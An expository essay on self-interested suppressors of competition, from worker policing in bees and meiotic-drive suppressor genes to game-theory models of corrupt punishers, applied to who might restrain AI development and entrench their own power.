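# The self-interest of enforcers, from insect policing to AI governance

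## What a suppressor of competition is, and why its own interest matters

In a honeybee colony, the queen lays nearly all the eggs. The workers, who are her daughters, cannot mate, but they have functioning ovaries and occasionally lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Another worker usually finds the egg and eats it. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher reported experiments in which workers discriminated strongly against male eggs that other workers had laid. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996), Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

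Biologists call this worker policing. Policing means stopping another group member from reproducing at the group's expense, by aggression or by destroying its eggs. Eating the egg may benefit the colony, because workers that lay eggs and fight over status spend less time foraging and rearing brood. The worker may also pass on more of her own genes, because a honeybee queen mates with ten to twenty males, so workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. And if the worker lays eggs herself, she removes competitors to her own offspring. Seeing her eat the egg is not enough to tell which of these benefits explains it.

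The same puzzle arises with human institutions. A licensing agency, an arms-control body or a dominant company may hold competitors back for the common good, for its own good, or for both. This matters in practice for artificial intelligence because many plans for making AI safer would give somebody the power to slow or stop other people's AI development. Whoever holds that power might use it to stay in power. The most extreme fear is that AI will let a few people gather political, economic or military control that nobody else can check.

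A suppressor is any actor or mechanism that limits competition among the members of a group, regardless of motive. The term covers an egg-eating worker insect, a gene that silences another gene, a government agency and a dominant firm.

### Why competition inside a group does damage

In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) gives the example of overgrazing, in which an individual that takes too much from a shared pasture may do better than its neighbours while the pasture yields less in total. *The evolution of competition and policing* extends this problem, the "tragedy of the commons", to microbes in one host, offspring in one family and genes in one organism.

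A member of a group can do better by helping the group produce more, or by taking a larger share of what it produces. Competing for larger shares takes effort and often damages the resource, so the group produces less. But a member that holds back while others compete ends up with less than they do, so restraint tends not to last, at least among members that are not close kin. If something prevents this competition, members can get ahead only by raising the group's output, and even those with no tie to one another will behave as though they shared a goal.

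Frank's standard example is fair meiosis. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it normally gives each of an organism's two copies of a chromosome an equal chance of being passed on. Neither copy can gain at the other's expense, so each spreads only if the organism as a whole leaves more offspring. When a gene does gain more than its equal chance, selection can favor suppressors among the many genes that lose as a result. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this arrangement to a parliament of genes.

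*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) gives many examples of the harm done when enforcement fails. In some stingless bees, larvae can determine whether they become queens or workers. About a fifth of the female larvae become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the excess at once. Some honeybee lineages lay eggs and escape policing, which can cause a colony to collapse. In cancer, a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the body.

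Biologists are interested in this partly because of major evolutionary transitions, the largest changes in the history of life, in which formerly independent units become parts of a larger one. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives the examples of microbes combining into the complex cell and cells into bodies. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, quoted in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, test for a transition by asking whether the former individuals "can replicate only as part of a larger whole". Ant and honeybee colonies, which have a permanent caste of workers, also count as a transition.

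A larger unit is liable to break up if its parts can still profit by outcompeting one another. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, divides each transition into the formation of a group, its maintenance, and its transformation into a group so integrated that it counts as an individual. He places worker policing under maintenance because it keeps an existing group stable. On his account, policing also prevents losses from conflict, which allows the colony to become larger and more complex.

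Jacobus Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, gives suppression a smaller role, arguing that conflict had very little to do with the origin of the transitions. On this view, the founding pair stayed together for life, so an early worker was as closely related to her siblings as she would have been to her own young. Helping therefore caused no conflict that needed suppressing, and policing affects only the later elaboration of colonies. Bourke agrees about the origin of multicellular bodies, whose first cells were clones. He disagrees about insects, because even when the founding pair is faithful, there can be conflict over which daughter should replace the queen if she fails. The dispute also matters outside biology. If Boomsma is right, suppression helps to run a cooperative group that formed for other reasons, and it would be a mistake to expect a strong enforcer to create common interests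 where none existed.

### Where the suppressor's interest and the group's part

Insect policing suggests that we should not sort suppressors of competition into public-spirited and selfish ones and trust only the former. In the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*, the queen mates once, and workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to hers, so kinship gives them no reason to protect her eggs at the expense of their sisters'. Yet nearly all worker-laid eggs get eaten. Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, conclude that this policing almost certainly arose from competition among workers over reproduction. They call it "selfish" policing, and others call it "corrupt". Policing that arises from rivalry can still serve the colony, as Ågren and colleagues say of worker policing in general.

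Ågren and colleagues define enforcement by its effect on selfish behaviour. Let *a* be the effort an individual puts into enforcement, *y* the amount of selfish behaviour it experiences from its partners, and *w* its fitness, roughly the number of descendants it leaves. The effort counts as enforcement if more of it reduces selfishness (d*y*/d*a* < 0). If selfishness also lowers the enforcer's fitness (d*w*/d*y* < 0), then enforcement raises that fitness, because the product of the two negative derivatives is positive.

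But effort may also pay the enforcer by a route that does not run through *y* at all. The chain rule splits the total effect in two:

d*w*/d*a* = (∂*w*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*a*) + ∂*w*/∂*a*

The first term is the gain from living among better-behaved partners, which other members will often share. The second is everything else: the enforcer's loss from enforcing, which is negative, and any private benefit, such as a rival's place in the brood. Policing that evolves only for the private benefit falls outside the strict definition, and Ågren and colleagues call it a by-product. The broader word "suppressor" covers both cases, because the relative size of the two terms is uncertain in a real institution.

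In these terms, the problem with self-interest is how much suppression it produces. If a group does best with moderate suppression but the suppressor's private reward grows with every further restriction, the suppressor will keep restricting after the group has stopped gaining. If there is no private reward and enforcing is burdensome, the suppressor will do too little. Frank describes this second problem, known as second-order defection, in which the individual that polices bears the burden while every cooperator shares the benefit whether or not it helped, so nobody has much reason to enforce. An enforcer with nothing to gain therefore isn't necessarily ideal. Some private reward may be needed, and the practical task is to keep it tied to results that the group also wants.

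Frank adds that stronger or richer individuals tend to take over the policing, because it takes a smaller fraction of what they have and they gain more from control. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that human enforcers powerful enough to punish those who do not cooperate may also be powerful enough to take resources from their clients and give nothing back. As a remedy, they propose a reputation system through which enforcers police each other. *Sanctions as honest signals* reports the more pessimistic conclusion that punishment between equals may mainly serve to establish who dominates whom.

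Genes and insects have no intentions, so calling suppression "in a gene's interest" just means that copies of the gene become more common when it suppresses competition. Frank cautions that talk of interests can mislead, because selection acts on immediate advantage, whatever the long-run benefit to the group. Officials and executives do have intentions, and they can also write down rules, foresee their effects and lobby for new ones.

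### Who could restrain competition in AI

The argument for restraint resembles the pasture problem. Each developer gains by moving faster than the others, and everyone bears the risk if developers sacrifice safety for speed. One large difference is that rivalry between companies often benefits their customers, so suppressing it does harm that has no close counterpart in a beehive. West and colleagues also note that not all cooperative groups are heading for a major transition, so we can't assume that AI companies are becoming parts of a larger unit.

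Four kinds of actor could do the suppressing:

- A public agency could refuse or delay permission to train or release a model.
- A treaty body could inspect what states and their companies build, and hold them to agreed limits.
- A dominant firm could restrict what its customers and rivals do with its models through contracts, access terms or technical control, which makes it a private regulator.
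- Whoever controls compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, could withhold the means of building a competing system.

Regulatory capture and bureaucratic self-interest look alike from outside because both can keep newcomers out of a market. In regulatory capture, firms steer their regulator towards their own interests. In bureaucratic self-interest, an agency pursues its own budget, powers, reputation or survival. Suppose an agency licenses large training runs. If it is captured, the leading companies persuade it to demand safety paperwork that only they can afford. If it is self-interested, it extends the licence requirement to small and fairly harmless models because a wider remit brings more staff, and the leading companies may dislike this as much as anyone.

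The difference between capture and an agency's own ambition matters because the remedies conflict. Distance from industry protects against capture, but an agency that is independent of everyone, with its own income and no minister or court able to overrule it, has the most room for ambition. With a private regulator the distinction disappears, because the company that enforces the rule also profits from it.

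Either danger can lead to entrenchment, the use of a position of control to make that position hard to contest or remove. Entrenchment can happen even when the rules are good and the officials are honest. An agency might do useful work for years while becoming the only place that holds the test data and trained staff that any successor would need. A lack of challengers also doesn't prove that people are content. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) describes how policing in insect societies can remove the incentive to act selfishly, so that few workers try to reproduce, which biologists call acquiescence. Companies that have stopped challenging their regulator may likewise have accepted the rules as fair, or they may have concluded that resistance is not worthwhile.

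### Three questions for every suppressor

To understand a suppressor's interest, we have to separate what it gains from a better-functioning group from what it would gain even if the group got nothing. An agency whose standing rises when accidents fall gains by making the group safer, while one whose income rises with the number of licences it issues can gain even if those licences prevent no accidents. For a firm, the test is whether a restriction would still be worth imposing if it did no harm to a competitor.

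*Does its own rule bind it?* Fair meiosis gives every chromosome the same chance of being passed on. A bumblebee worker that eats other workers' eggs but lays her own is exempt from the rule she enforces. Ågren and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in banded mongooses. When experimenters made a subordinate female reproduce without the dominants, her offspring were killed. Among people, the rule itself can include the exemption, as in a two-tier regime that permits some parties a capability and forbids it to the rest. An exemption can have a sound reason, since inspectors may need tools that others should not have, but it also gives the exempt party an interest in keeping the rule after the reason has gone.

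*Who can change or remove a suppressor?* Ågren and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single powerful party, such as a host that controls the microbes living in it, from enforcement by a majority, as among the workers of a colony. No honeybee worker can gain a monopoly on laying eggs by eating those of other workers, because thousands of others would eat hers too. A lone enforcer faces no such check unless an outsider can provide one. The outsider might be a legislature or court for an agency, the member states for a treaty body, or a competitor that customers can switch to for a firm. Formal power to remove a suppressor is of little use if nobody else could do its job.

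No single kind of evidence can answer these questions for AI. A formal model can show under what assumptions a self-interested suppressor helps or harms, but not whether those assumptions hold in Washington or Beijing. Researchers who study insects and genes can intervene experimentally, which is seldom possible with governments. Ågren and colleagues observe that the best evidence of enforcement often comes from manipulations that simulate a rebellion, because effective enforcement otherwise leaves little to see. A researcher can slip a worker's egg into a comb and time its removal, but nobody can suspend a national regulator in half the country to measure its effect. Biology can therefore establish that a mechanism is real and suggest where else to look for it, but it proves nothing about institutions, which have laws, budgets and elections.

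Laboratory experiments on people are closer to AI governance than insect studies are, but their stakes are small and their time horizons short. Histories of licensing and of the nuclear treaty deal with real institutions over decades, though it is hard to say what would have happened without those institutions. Interviews and records from AI oversight bear directly on AI governance, but the oversight bodies are young and the people in them have reputations to protect. Scenario studies and expert surveys can cover situations that have not yet occurred, but they measure informed opinion.

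## Evolutionary models of when suppression pays the suppressor

Ants, bees and wasps determine sex through a system called haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs become females, with one set of chromosomes from each parent, while unfertilised eggs become males, with a single set from their mother. Because a male has only one set, his sperm are genetically identical, and he gives every daughter the same genes. We can use these facts to work out who gains when a colony member eats a worker's egg.

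### The relatedness argument

Relatedness here is the chance that a gene picked at random from one animal is also present, by descent, in another. A queen passes half her genes to each son, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. Workers are her daughters and pass on half of what they received from her, so her relatedness to a worker's son is 1/4. A worker's relatedness to her own son is also 1/2. Her relatedness to her brother, the queen's son, is 1/4, because half her genes came from the queen and each of those has an even chance of being in him too.

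A worker's relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males her mother mated with. Suppose *n* males fathered equal shares of the workers. Any two workers share 1/4 of their genes through their mother. They have the same father with probability 1/*n*, in which case they also share the paternal half of their genes, so this adds 1/(2*n*) on average. A sister passes half her genes to her son, so a worker's relatedness to that nephew is half of 1/4 + 1/(2*n*), or 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

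With one mate this comes to 3/8, so workers are more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers. With two mates they are equally related to both, at 1/4, and with more than two they are more closely related to their brothers. The table shows how much relatedness each female gains when another male replaces a worker's egg. The replacement is a son of the queen, except in the case of a worker that lays eggs, where it is her own son.

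| Males the queen mates with (*n*) | Worker's relatedness to another worker's son | Queen's gain | Non-laying worker's gain | Laying worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | +0.25 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The queen gains the same amount however often she mates. A laying worker gains at any *n* because her relatedness to a nephew is never more than 3/8, while her relatedness to her own son is always 1/2. This arithmetic underlies selfish policing in bumblebees, where the queen mates once. It assumes that the worker's own egg replaces the one she removes. If the queen's egg might replace it instead, a worker whose mother mated once loses 1/8 whenever that happens, so she gains on average only if her own egg has a better than even chance. With two or more matings, she gains on average if her egg has any chance of being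 the replacement.

According to Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, Starr first made the relatedness argument in 1984, and Woyciechowski and Łomnicki confirmed the threshold of two matings with a genetic calculation in 1987. A year later Ratnieks added the effect of policing on how many young the colony can raise, which the table leaves out.

### The efficiency argument

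If policing makes egg-laying workers do more work, a worker may gain from it even when each egg she destroys is more closely related to her than the one that replaces it. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, mention that policing may also benefit workers because they are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, and killing males in the egg makes room for females while wasting few resources.

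Ratnieks expected policing to raise a colony's output, since workers can do it while cleaning cells and can recover some of the food in the egg. But policing also takes time, and workers sometimes destroy the queen's eggs by mistake. Olejarz and colleagues therefore let output go either way. They followed the spread of a policing gene through a population of colonies, where *P* is the share of males that are the queen's sons and *R* is the rate at which the colony produces new queens and males. For mutations of small effect, selection favours more policing if

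*R*′/*P*′ > (2 − *n*)*R* / [2(2 + *n* + *nP*)]

The left side is the change in output caused by extra policing, divided by the resulting increase in the queen's share of males. The right side is the least favourable value of this ratio at which policing still spreads.

Suppose the queen produces half the males and output is 1. If she mated once, the right side is 1/7, so policing spreads only if each additional percentage point in her share of males raises output by at least 0.14 per cent. If she mated twice, the right side is zero, and policing spreads exactly when it raises output. If she mated ten times, the right side is about −0.24. Policing can then spread even if each additional point lowers output by nearly a quarter of a per cent, because workers gain enough from rearing brothers instead of nephews to make up for the smaller brood.

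If policing leaves the colony's output unchanged, the model gives the classic result for mutations of any size: a gene for policing cannot invade when the queen mates once, is neutral when she mates twice, and invades when she mates three times. But very small changes in output can reverse this. In one example with a singly mated queen, she produces 99 per cent of the males when half the workers police and 100 per cent when all do. Policing then evolves if output rises by 0.1 per cent when half the workers police and by 0.31 per cent when all do. With three matings and similarly effective policing, output losses of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent are enough to stop policing from invading.

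The thresholds are this small partly because of the numbers chosen. If half the workers can already remove nearly all the worker-laid eggs, recruiting the other half hardly changes whose sons the colony rears, so a slight change in output can determine whether selection favours full policing. If policing by half the workers instead makes only 75 per cent of males the queen's, and output rises in proportion to the number policing, the same condition requires full policing to raise output by nearly 7 per cent, against about 0.25 per cent in the 99 per cent case. Relatedness can therefore still matter, and how much depends on how far an additional enforcer changes the outcome, which researchers would have to measure in each species.

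The model also distinguishes whether policing can spread when rare from whether it can persist once all workers do it, which the relatedness argument treats as a single condition. Depending on how output varies with the number of police, policing may fail to spread when rare yet be stable where it already exists, or it may spread and then settle at a level where only some workers police. A suppressor's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it would arise again if removed.

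Olejarz and colleagues go further and reject inclusive fitness theory, the usual method of adding up an individual's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness. That dispute extends well beyond policing, but it does not affect the threshold of two matings. The relatedness argument and their own calculation both give that threshold when output is constant.

### When the queen does the suppressing

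A queen can also stop her workers from reproducing, by eating their eggs, attacking them, or giving off chemicals that keep their ovaries from developing. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, modelled a gene with this effect. Without it, the queen produces a share *p* of the males and the colony's output is *r*. With it, these become *p*′ and *r*′. The gene can invade if

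*r*′/*r* > 1 − (*p*′ − *p*)/(2 + *p* + *p*′)

and, once every queen has it, it resists replacement by the old version if

*r*′/*r* > 1 − (*p*′ − *p*)/[2(1 + *p*′)]

Neither condition depends on the number of matings. Both right-hand sides are below 1 whenever control increases the queen's share, so control can spread even when it makes the colony less productive. If the queen goes from producing half the males to all of them, the thresholds are about 0.857 and 0.875. Controlling queens can therefore take over the population even if they reduce each colony's output by up to an eighth.

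But workers can evolve too, so Olejarz and colleagues next introduced a mutation that makes workers immune to the queen's control and asked whether it spreads. They call the control coercive if the mutation spreads, and regard the queen's chemical as an honest signal that workers do well to obey if it does not. In the same case, with a singly mated queen, a recessive resistance gene, and output that changes in proportion to the number of sterile workers, resistance fails only if control has raised the colony's output by more than about 13 per cent. Between a loss of 12.5 per cent and a gain of 13 per cent, the queen's control spreads, but worker resistance then undoes it. The model thus predicts long arms races, with control lasting only where it has raised the colony's output substantially.

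Control might last without such a gain at the start in two ways. First, the calculation assumes that one mutation can undo the queen's control, but Olejarz and colleagues doubt that this is always true, because she may use a mixture of chemicals as well as force. Second, the colony may change after she takes control. Workers that cannot reproduce gain more from helping, so selection may make them better at it, until colony output is so high that resistance is no longer advantageous, even though the control began as coercion.

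### The parliament of genes

Genes within one body can also compete. A meiotic driver is a gene that gets into more than its fair half of an organism's offspring, often by destroying the sperm or spores that lack it. In *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, Leigh (1977) observed that such a gene can spread through a population even as it raises the death rate. His idea of a parliament of genes, which he put forward in 1971, explains why this doesn't ruin every organism. Thousands of genes lose from the damage, so sooner or later a mutation in one of them is likely to suppress the driver. He supported the argument with a model of a gene that distorts the sex ratio and a second gene that suppresses the first.

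Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, examined how far this protection goes. In their model, a selfish gene alters some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, and is passed on more often as a result. A parent with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of half, but the altered trait reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*<sub>trait</sub>. The gene spreads if *c*<sub>trait</sub> < *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>). With *t* = 0.5, for example, it can spread through the whole population even if it reduces each organism's number of offspring by nearly a third. Once every organism has two copies, the gene no longer has a transmission advantage because there is no other version to replace, but the organisms still have fewer offspring.

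A mutation now produces a suppressor on another chromosome, which silences the distorter and restores the trait. An organism with the suppressor loses *c*<sub>sup</sub> in fitness, while one with an unsuppressed distorter loses *c*<sub>trait</sub>, so the suppressor spreads if *c*<sub>sup</sub> < *c*<sub>trait</sub>. As it spreads, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears from the population. If the suppressor is always active, even in organisms without the distorter, the distorter may survive but has no effect.

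Some harm remains because a distorter goes unsuppressed when it does less damage than suppressing it would. In one example that Scott and West plot, suppression reduces an organism's offspring by 15 per cent. They expect the real reduction to be small, because cells can silence a gene before making any protein from it. They also find that distorters tend to evolve until they are suppressed. A mutant that distorts slightly more strongly is usually transmitted more often and displaces the weaker version, until the distorter does more damage than suppression would.

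Suppressors take time to appear, so new distorters can do damage in the meantime. Scott and West divide the genome into the "cabal", the genes that would gain from a given distortion, and the "commonwealth", all the rest. If *θ* is the cabal's share of the genome and *k* the strength of a distorter, the average distortion over evolutionary time is about *kθ*/(1 − *θ*), provided that distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene. They estimate that about 4 per cent of genes in women would gain from a bias towards daughters, which gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent of *k*. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't affect this average, because increasing either makes distorters and suppressors arise faster by the same factor. When the cabal approaches half the genome, several distorters can be active at once and the commonwealth's protection becomes much less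 dependable. Scott and West allow that serious distortion can evolve, but argue that it is not the usual outcome.

### Linked and unlinked suppressors

The parliament argument relies on the number of genes that lose from drive, but genes near the driver on the same chromosome have more at stake than the rest. Two genes are linked if they sit close together on a chromosome and so usually pass to the same offspring. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked and pass on independently. In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) asked whether the suppressor is more likely to come from genes linked to the driver or from unlinked genes.

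In his model the driver, *D*, competes with an ordinary version of the same gene, *d*. A parent with one of each passes *D* to a fraction (1 + *δ*)/2 of its offspring. An organism with two copies of *D* loses a fraction *s* of its fitness, but one copy does no harm. If *δ* is smaller than *s*, the gain from drive balances the loss from double copies when *D* makes up a fraction *p* = *δ*/*s* of all copies of the gene. If *δ* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1, for example, a parent with one of each passes the driver to 52.5 per cent of its offspring, and the driver makes up half of all copies. A quarter of organisms then carry two copies, and average fitness is 0.975. One copy of a suppressor, *M*, now enters this population, where it restores fair transmission and has no other effect.

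In the first case, *M* is on a different chromosome, so half of the parent's offspring inherit *M* whether or not it stops drive. Suppression therefore cannot increase *M*'s own transmission, and *M* benefits only through healthier descendants, fewer of which inherit *D*. In a mixed parent, suppression reduces the share of offspring that inherit *D* by *δ*/2, or 2.5 percentage points. Each offspring spared *D* is better off by *ps*, or 0.05 on average, because *D* does harm only if the other parent supplies a second copy. Half the population are mixed parents, so one generation of suppression gives an advantage of 0.5 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.000625. The association between *M* and *d* carries over in part to later generations, which roughly doubles the advantage to 0.00125.

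If *M* instead arises right beside the driver's position, its fate depends on which version is there. If it is next to *D*, it disables the drive of the chromosome that carries it and almost certainly dies out with that chromosome. If it is next to *d*, it protects its own transmission. An ordinary copy of *d* is paired with *D* half the time and loses 5 per cent of its transmission in those cases, an average loss of *pδ* = 0.025. A copy of *d* linked to *M* avoids this loss, whether or not *M* makes the parent any healthier.

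Veller prefers to explain the same gain by comparing *M* with the population average. *M* does better, he says, because it is permanently attached to the fitter version of the gene and so never ends up in an organism with two copies of *D*. That advantage is about *p*²*s*, which is also 0.025, or twenty times the unlinked suppressor's gain. The two figures agree because the population is at the point where the driver's gain in transmission equals its loss in fitness. Whether the linked suppressor's gain is called "transmission" or "fitness" therefore depends on what one compares it with.

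A new gene usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. Its chance of becoming established is about twice its advantage, which is 1 in 400 for the unlinked suppressor. The linked suppressor's chance is 1 in 20 if it lands beside *d*, which happens half the time, so its overall chance is 1 in 40. In general, the unlinked suppressor's chance is 2*δ* times the linked one's, so its relative chance improves as drive gets stronger. This ratio doesn't depend on the harm *s*, which surprised Veller because people usually think of unlinked genes as the ones that respond to the harm.

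Unlinked genes can make up for their weaker incentive by being more numerous. If chromosomes are equal in length and never exchange segments, and suppressors are equally likely to arise anywhere, unlinked suppression becomes more likely than linked suppression once a species has more than 1 + 1/(2*δ*) chromosomes in a set, or more than 11 in this example. With strong drive, a few chromosomes are enough.

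A cost of suppression changes the outcome more drastically. If *M* reduces its bearer's fitness by 1 per cent, this far exceeds the unlinked suppressor's advantage of 0.125 per cent, so no gene on any other chromosome can spread by suppressing the driver, however many such genes there are. A linked suppressor beside *d* can still spread, because its advantage is 2.5 per cent. Enforcement then comes only from the few genes whose own advantage from suppression exceeds its cost.

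This seems to conflict with Scott and West, in whose model an unlinked suppressor spreads whenever it does less harm than it prevents. The results differ because the two suppressors benefit different organisms. Scott and West's suppressor cures the organism that carries it, which gains the whole of *c*<sub>trait</sub>. Veller's does not help an organism that already has two copies of *D*. It only improves the odds for the next generation, so most of its benefit goes to organisms that do not carry it.

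### How closely the returns match

Any of these suppressors may help or harm the group, though none of them has a motive. A queen's control gene has the same transmission advantage whether it raises her colony's output by a fifth or lowers it by a tenth, and it spreads in both cases. Workers' interests match the colony's most closely when the queen has mated exactly twice. A non-laying worker is then equally related, on average, to brothers and nephews, so whether policing spreads depends only on its effect on output. If the queen has mated ten times, the worker is more closely related to brothers than to nephews, and selection can favour more policing than is good for the colony.

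A suppressor's private stake can also benefit the organism. In Veller's model, a linked suppressor gets most of its advantage from its own position on the chromosome, but as it spreads it eliminates *D*, and average fitness rises from 0.975 towards 1, just as it would with a suppressor from the parliament of genes. The suppressor and the organism both gain because drive ends. If a gene sat beside *D* instead, selection could favour it for making the drive stronger.

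The institutional counterpart of the policing model's rate of exchange would be how much harm to everyone else an agency or dominant firm would accept for a little more control. Biologists can, at least in principle, measure the rate for an insect colony by counting the young and testing their parentage. The models also hold fixed much that people can change. Unlike a queen's gene, people can offer bargains to those they control, hide the harm they do to them, and rewrite the rules to suit themselves.

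## Game-theory and public-choice models of self-interested enforcers

Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, argued that enforcement is not hopeless even if nobody is trustworthy. He was addressing a problem raised by the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards. An inspector who might take bribes needs someone to watch him, and if nobody is trustworthy, each watcher needs another, seemingly without end.

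Economists often look for rules that lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Some argue that such rules enforce themselves. Hurwicz objected that this argument covers only the moves that the rules allow. In what he called the true game, people can also break the rules. Enforcement succeeds when people, including the enforcers, gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

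Hurwicz described several ways to stop the regress of guards who need guarding. Three guards can form a circle, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first, who guards the treasure, also watches the third. His condition is that watching a guard makes that guard honest, which is a strong assumption. If the three can steal a treasure worth 90 and split it equally, each gains 30 by keeping quiet, so self-interest sustains the circle only if exposing the others pays a guard more than 30.

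The regress can also end with people Hurwicz called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or standing to restrain the guards below them. He thought such people were rare but did exist. Without them, voters can dismiss a corrupt official's supervisor, provided the supervisor is elected, the voting is free and the public is angry enough to act. Ambition is sometimes enough to make officials act against corruption below them. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials organised a sting that also advanced their own careers.

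### Corrupt punishers who keep others honest

In evolutionary game theory, players imitate or inherit strategies rather than calculate them, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Power and Corruption* (Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, 2011) used this approach to study police who break the rules they enforce. Its model has four strategies, because a player may cooperate or defect and may or may not punish defectors. When punished, defectors who punish others get a lighter penalty than defectors who don't.

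*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) returns to this game and simulates it with these payoffs. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Punishing someone reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.2. Let *p* be the penalty for an ordinary defector and *q* the penalty for a defecting punisher. Corruption is stable if *p* > *q* + 0.2.

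Suppose *p* is 6 and *q* is 3.8. The population can settle at 60 per cent cooperators who never punish and 40 per cent corrupt punishers. A cooperator gets 2 on meeting another cooperator and loses 1 on meeting a punisher, for an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A corrupt punisher gets 4 on meeting a cooperator and loses 4 on meeting another punisher, which also averages 0.8. An ordinary defector would average zero. Corrupt policing leaves people better off than universal defection (a payoff of 0) but much worse off than universal cooperation (a payoff of 2).

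This works only because corrupt punishers also punish one another. If *q* falls to 1.5, only about a quarter of the population cooperates and the average payoff is −0.22, which is worse than having no police. If *q* falls below 0.8, cooperators disappear. The police can therefore be punished less than everyone else, but if they are hardly punished at all, the cooperation they depend on collapses.

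Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán had suggested that policymakers might use corruption to benefit society. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin doubted this, since corruption in real societies is associated with more crime, less trust and less investment. They simplified the game by making it equally costly to punish either kind of defector, and they added a small reward for punishers. Each non-punisher who cooperates pays 0.01 to any punisher they meet. This payment, which might take the form of status or a tax, is a twentieth of the cost of punishing someone once. Where nobody defects, punishers bear no punishment costs, so even this small reward leaves them better off than cooperators who never punish.

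With the payment, a population of honest punishers ("righteousness") is stable if both penalties exceed 2, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. (A slightly lower *q* can also be enough, with a few corrupt punishers remaining.) When *p* is 6 and *q* is 3.8, corruption and righteousness are both stable, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Simulations that started from near-universal cooperation ended in defection or corruption. Up to 80 per cent of those that started from near-universal corruption ended in righteousness, most often when the two penalties were severe and about equal. Established honest punishment survived even if punishers again faced lighter penalties, as long as both penalties stayed above 2.

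The result depends on whether the payment leaves punishers with a net gain or a net loss. Even a small loss makes honest punishment unstable. Honest punishment can also disappear by chance if some cooperators stop paying, because nothing selects against them while there are no defectors to punish. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018) models groups in which powerful individuals can more easily punish others and escape punishment. In that model, large power gaps let a selfish minority keep everyone else altruistic, while more equal power leads to punishment by the whole group.

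### Citizens who stop checking

*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models enforcers as a separate population of umpires. Two players each decide whether to help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. Both pay the umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines a player 2 for not helping, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead. A player can pay another 0.1 to find out in advance whether the umpire is honest, and leave if they would prefer the other kind.

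When all the umpires are honest, cooperators who don't check earn 0.3 each and those who do earn 0.2, so people stop checking. Corrupt umpires then lose no clients, and bribes from a few defectors give them an advantage. As corrupt umpires spread, defection starts to pay off, and only the cooperators who check do well. Once every umpire is corrupt, the players settle at three-quarters cooperators who check and one-quarter defectors who don't.

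By then, a corrupt umpire keeps a pair of clients only if both are defectors, which happens one time in sixteen, so the average income is 0.05 per pair. An honest umpire would keep every pair and earn 0.4. Honest umpires therefore take over, checking becomes a waste of money again, and the cycle restarts. In simulations with ten umpires, honest ones outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. In larger populations, or when information costs more, the swings can shrink until corruption holds steady.

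Honesty returns in this model because checking has a low cost (it must be below about 0.28 with these payoffs) and because dissatisfied players can leave. Lee and colleagues compare players who leave to an international company that avoids a country with a bad reputation. An AI developer that distrusts its national regulator often can't leave without giving up the market, so a corrupt regulator might lose little income. Lee and colleagues concede that documented cases of regular corruption cycles are hard to find, and suggest that chance, delays and layers of government obscure the cycles.

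### Why a weaker central punisher can do better

*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) models what happens when ordinary people can also punish one another. Members of a population of 100 meet in groups of five and choose whether to contribute to a shared project. Some contributors, the peer-punishers, fine free-riders directly at their own expense. Others, the pool-punishers, pay into a central authority, which fines everyone who doesn't pay in, including peer-punishers.

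Without bribery, pool-punishers take over the population, and they do so sooner when central fines are heavier. Abdallah and colleagues then added "corruptors", who contribute nothing to the project and pay the authority a smaller fee to leave them alone. With corruptors and heavy central fines, the long-run population includes 35 per cent pool-punishers, 20 per cent people who stay out of the project, 19 per cent corruptors and 11 per cent ordinary free-riders, and only about half of the population contributes. With corruptors and light fines, 93 per cent are peer-punishers and about 95 per cent contribute.

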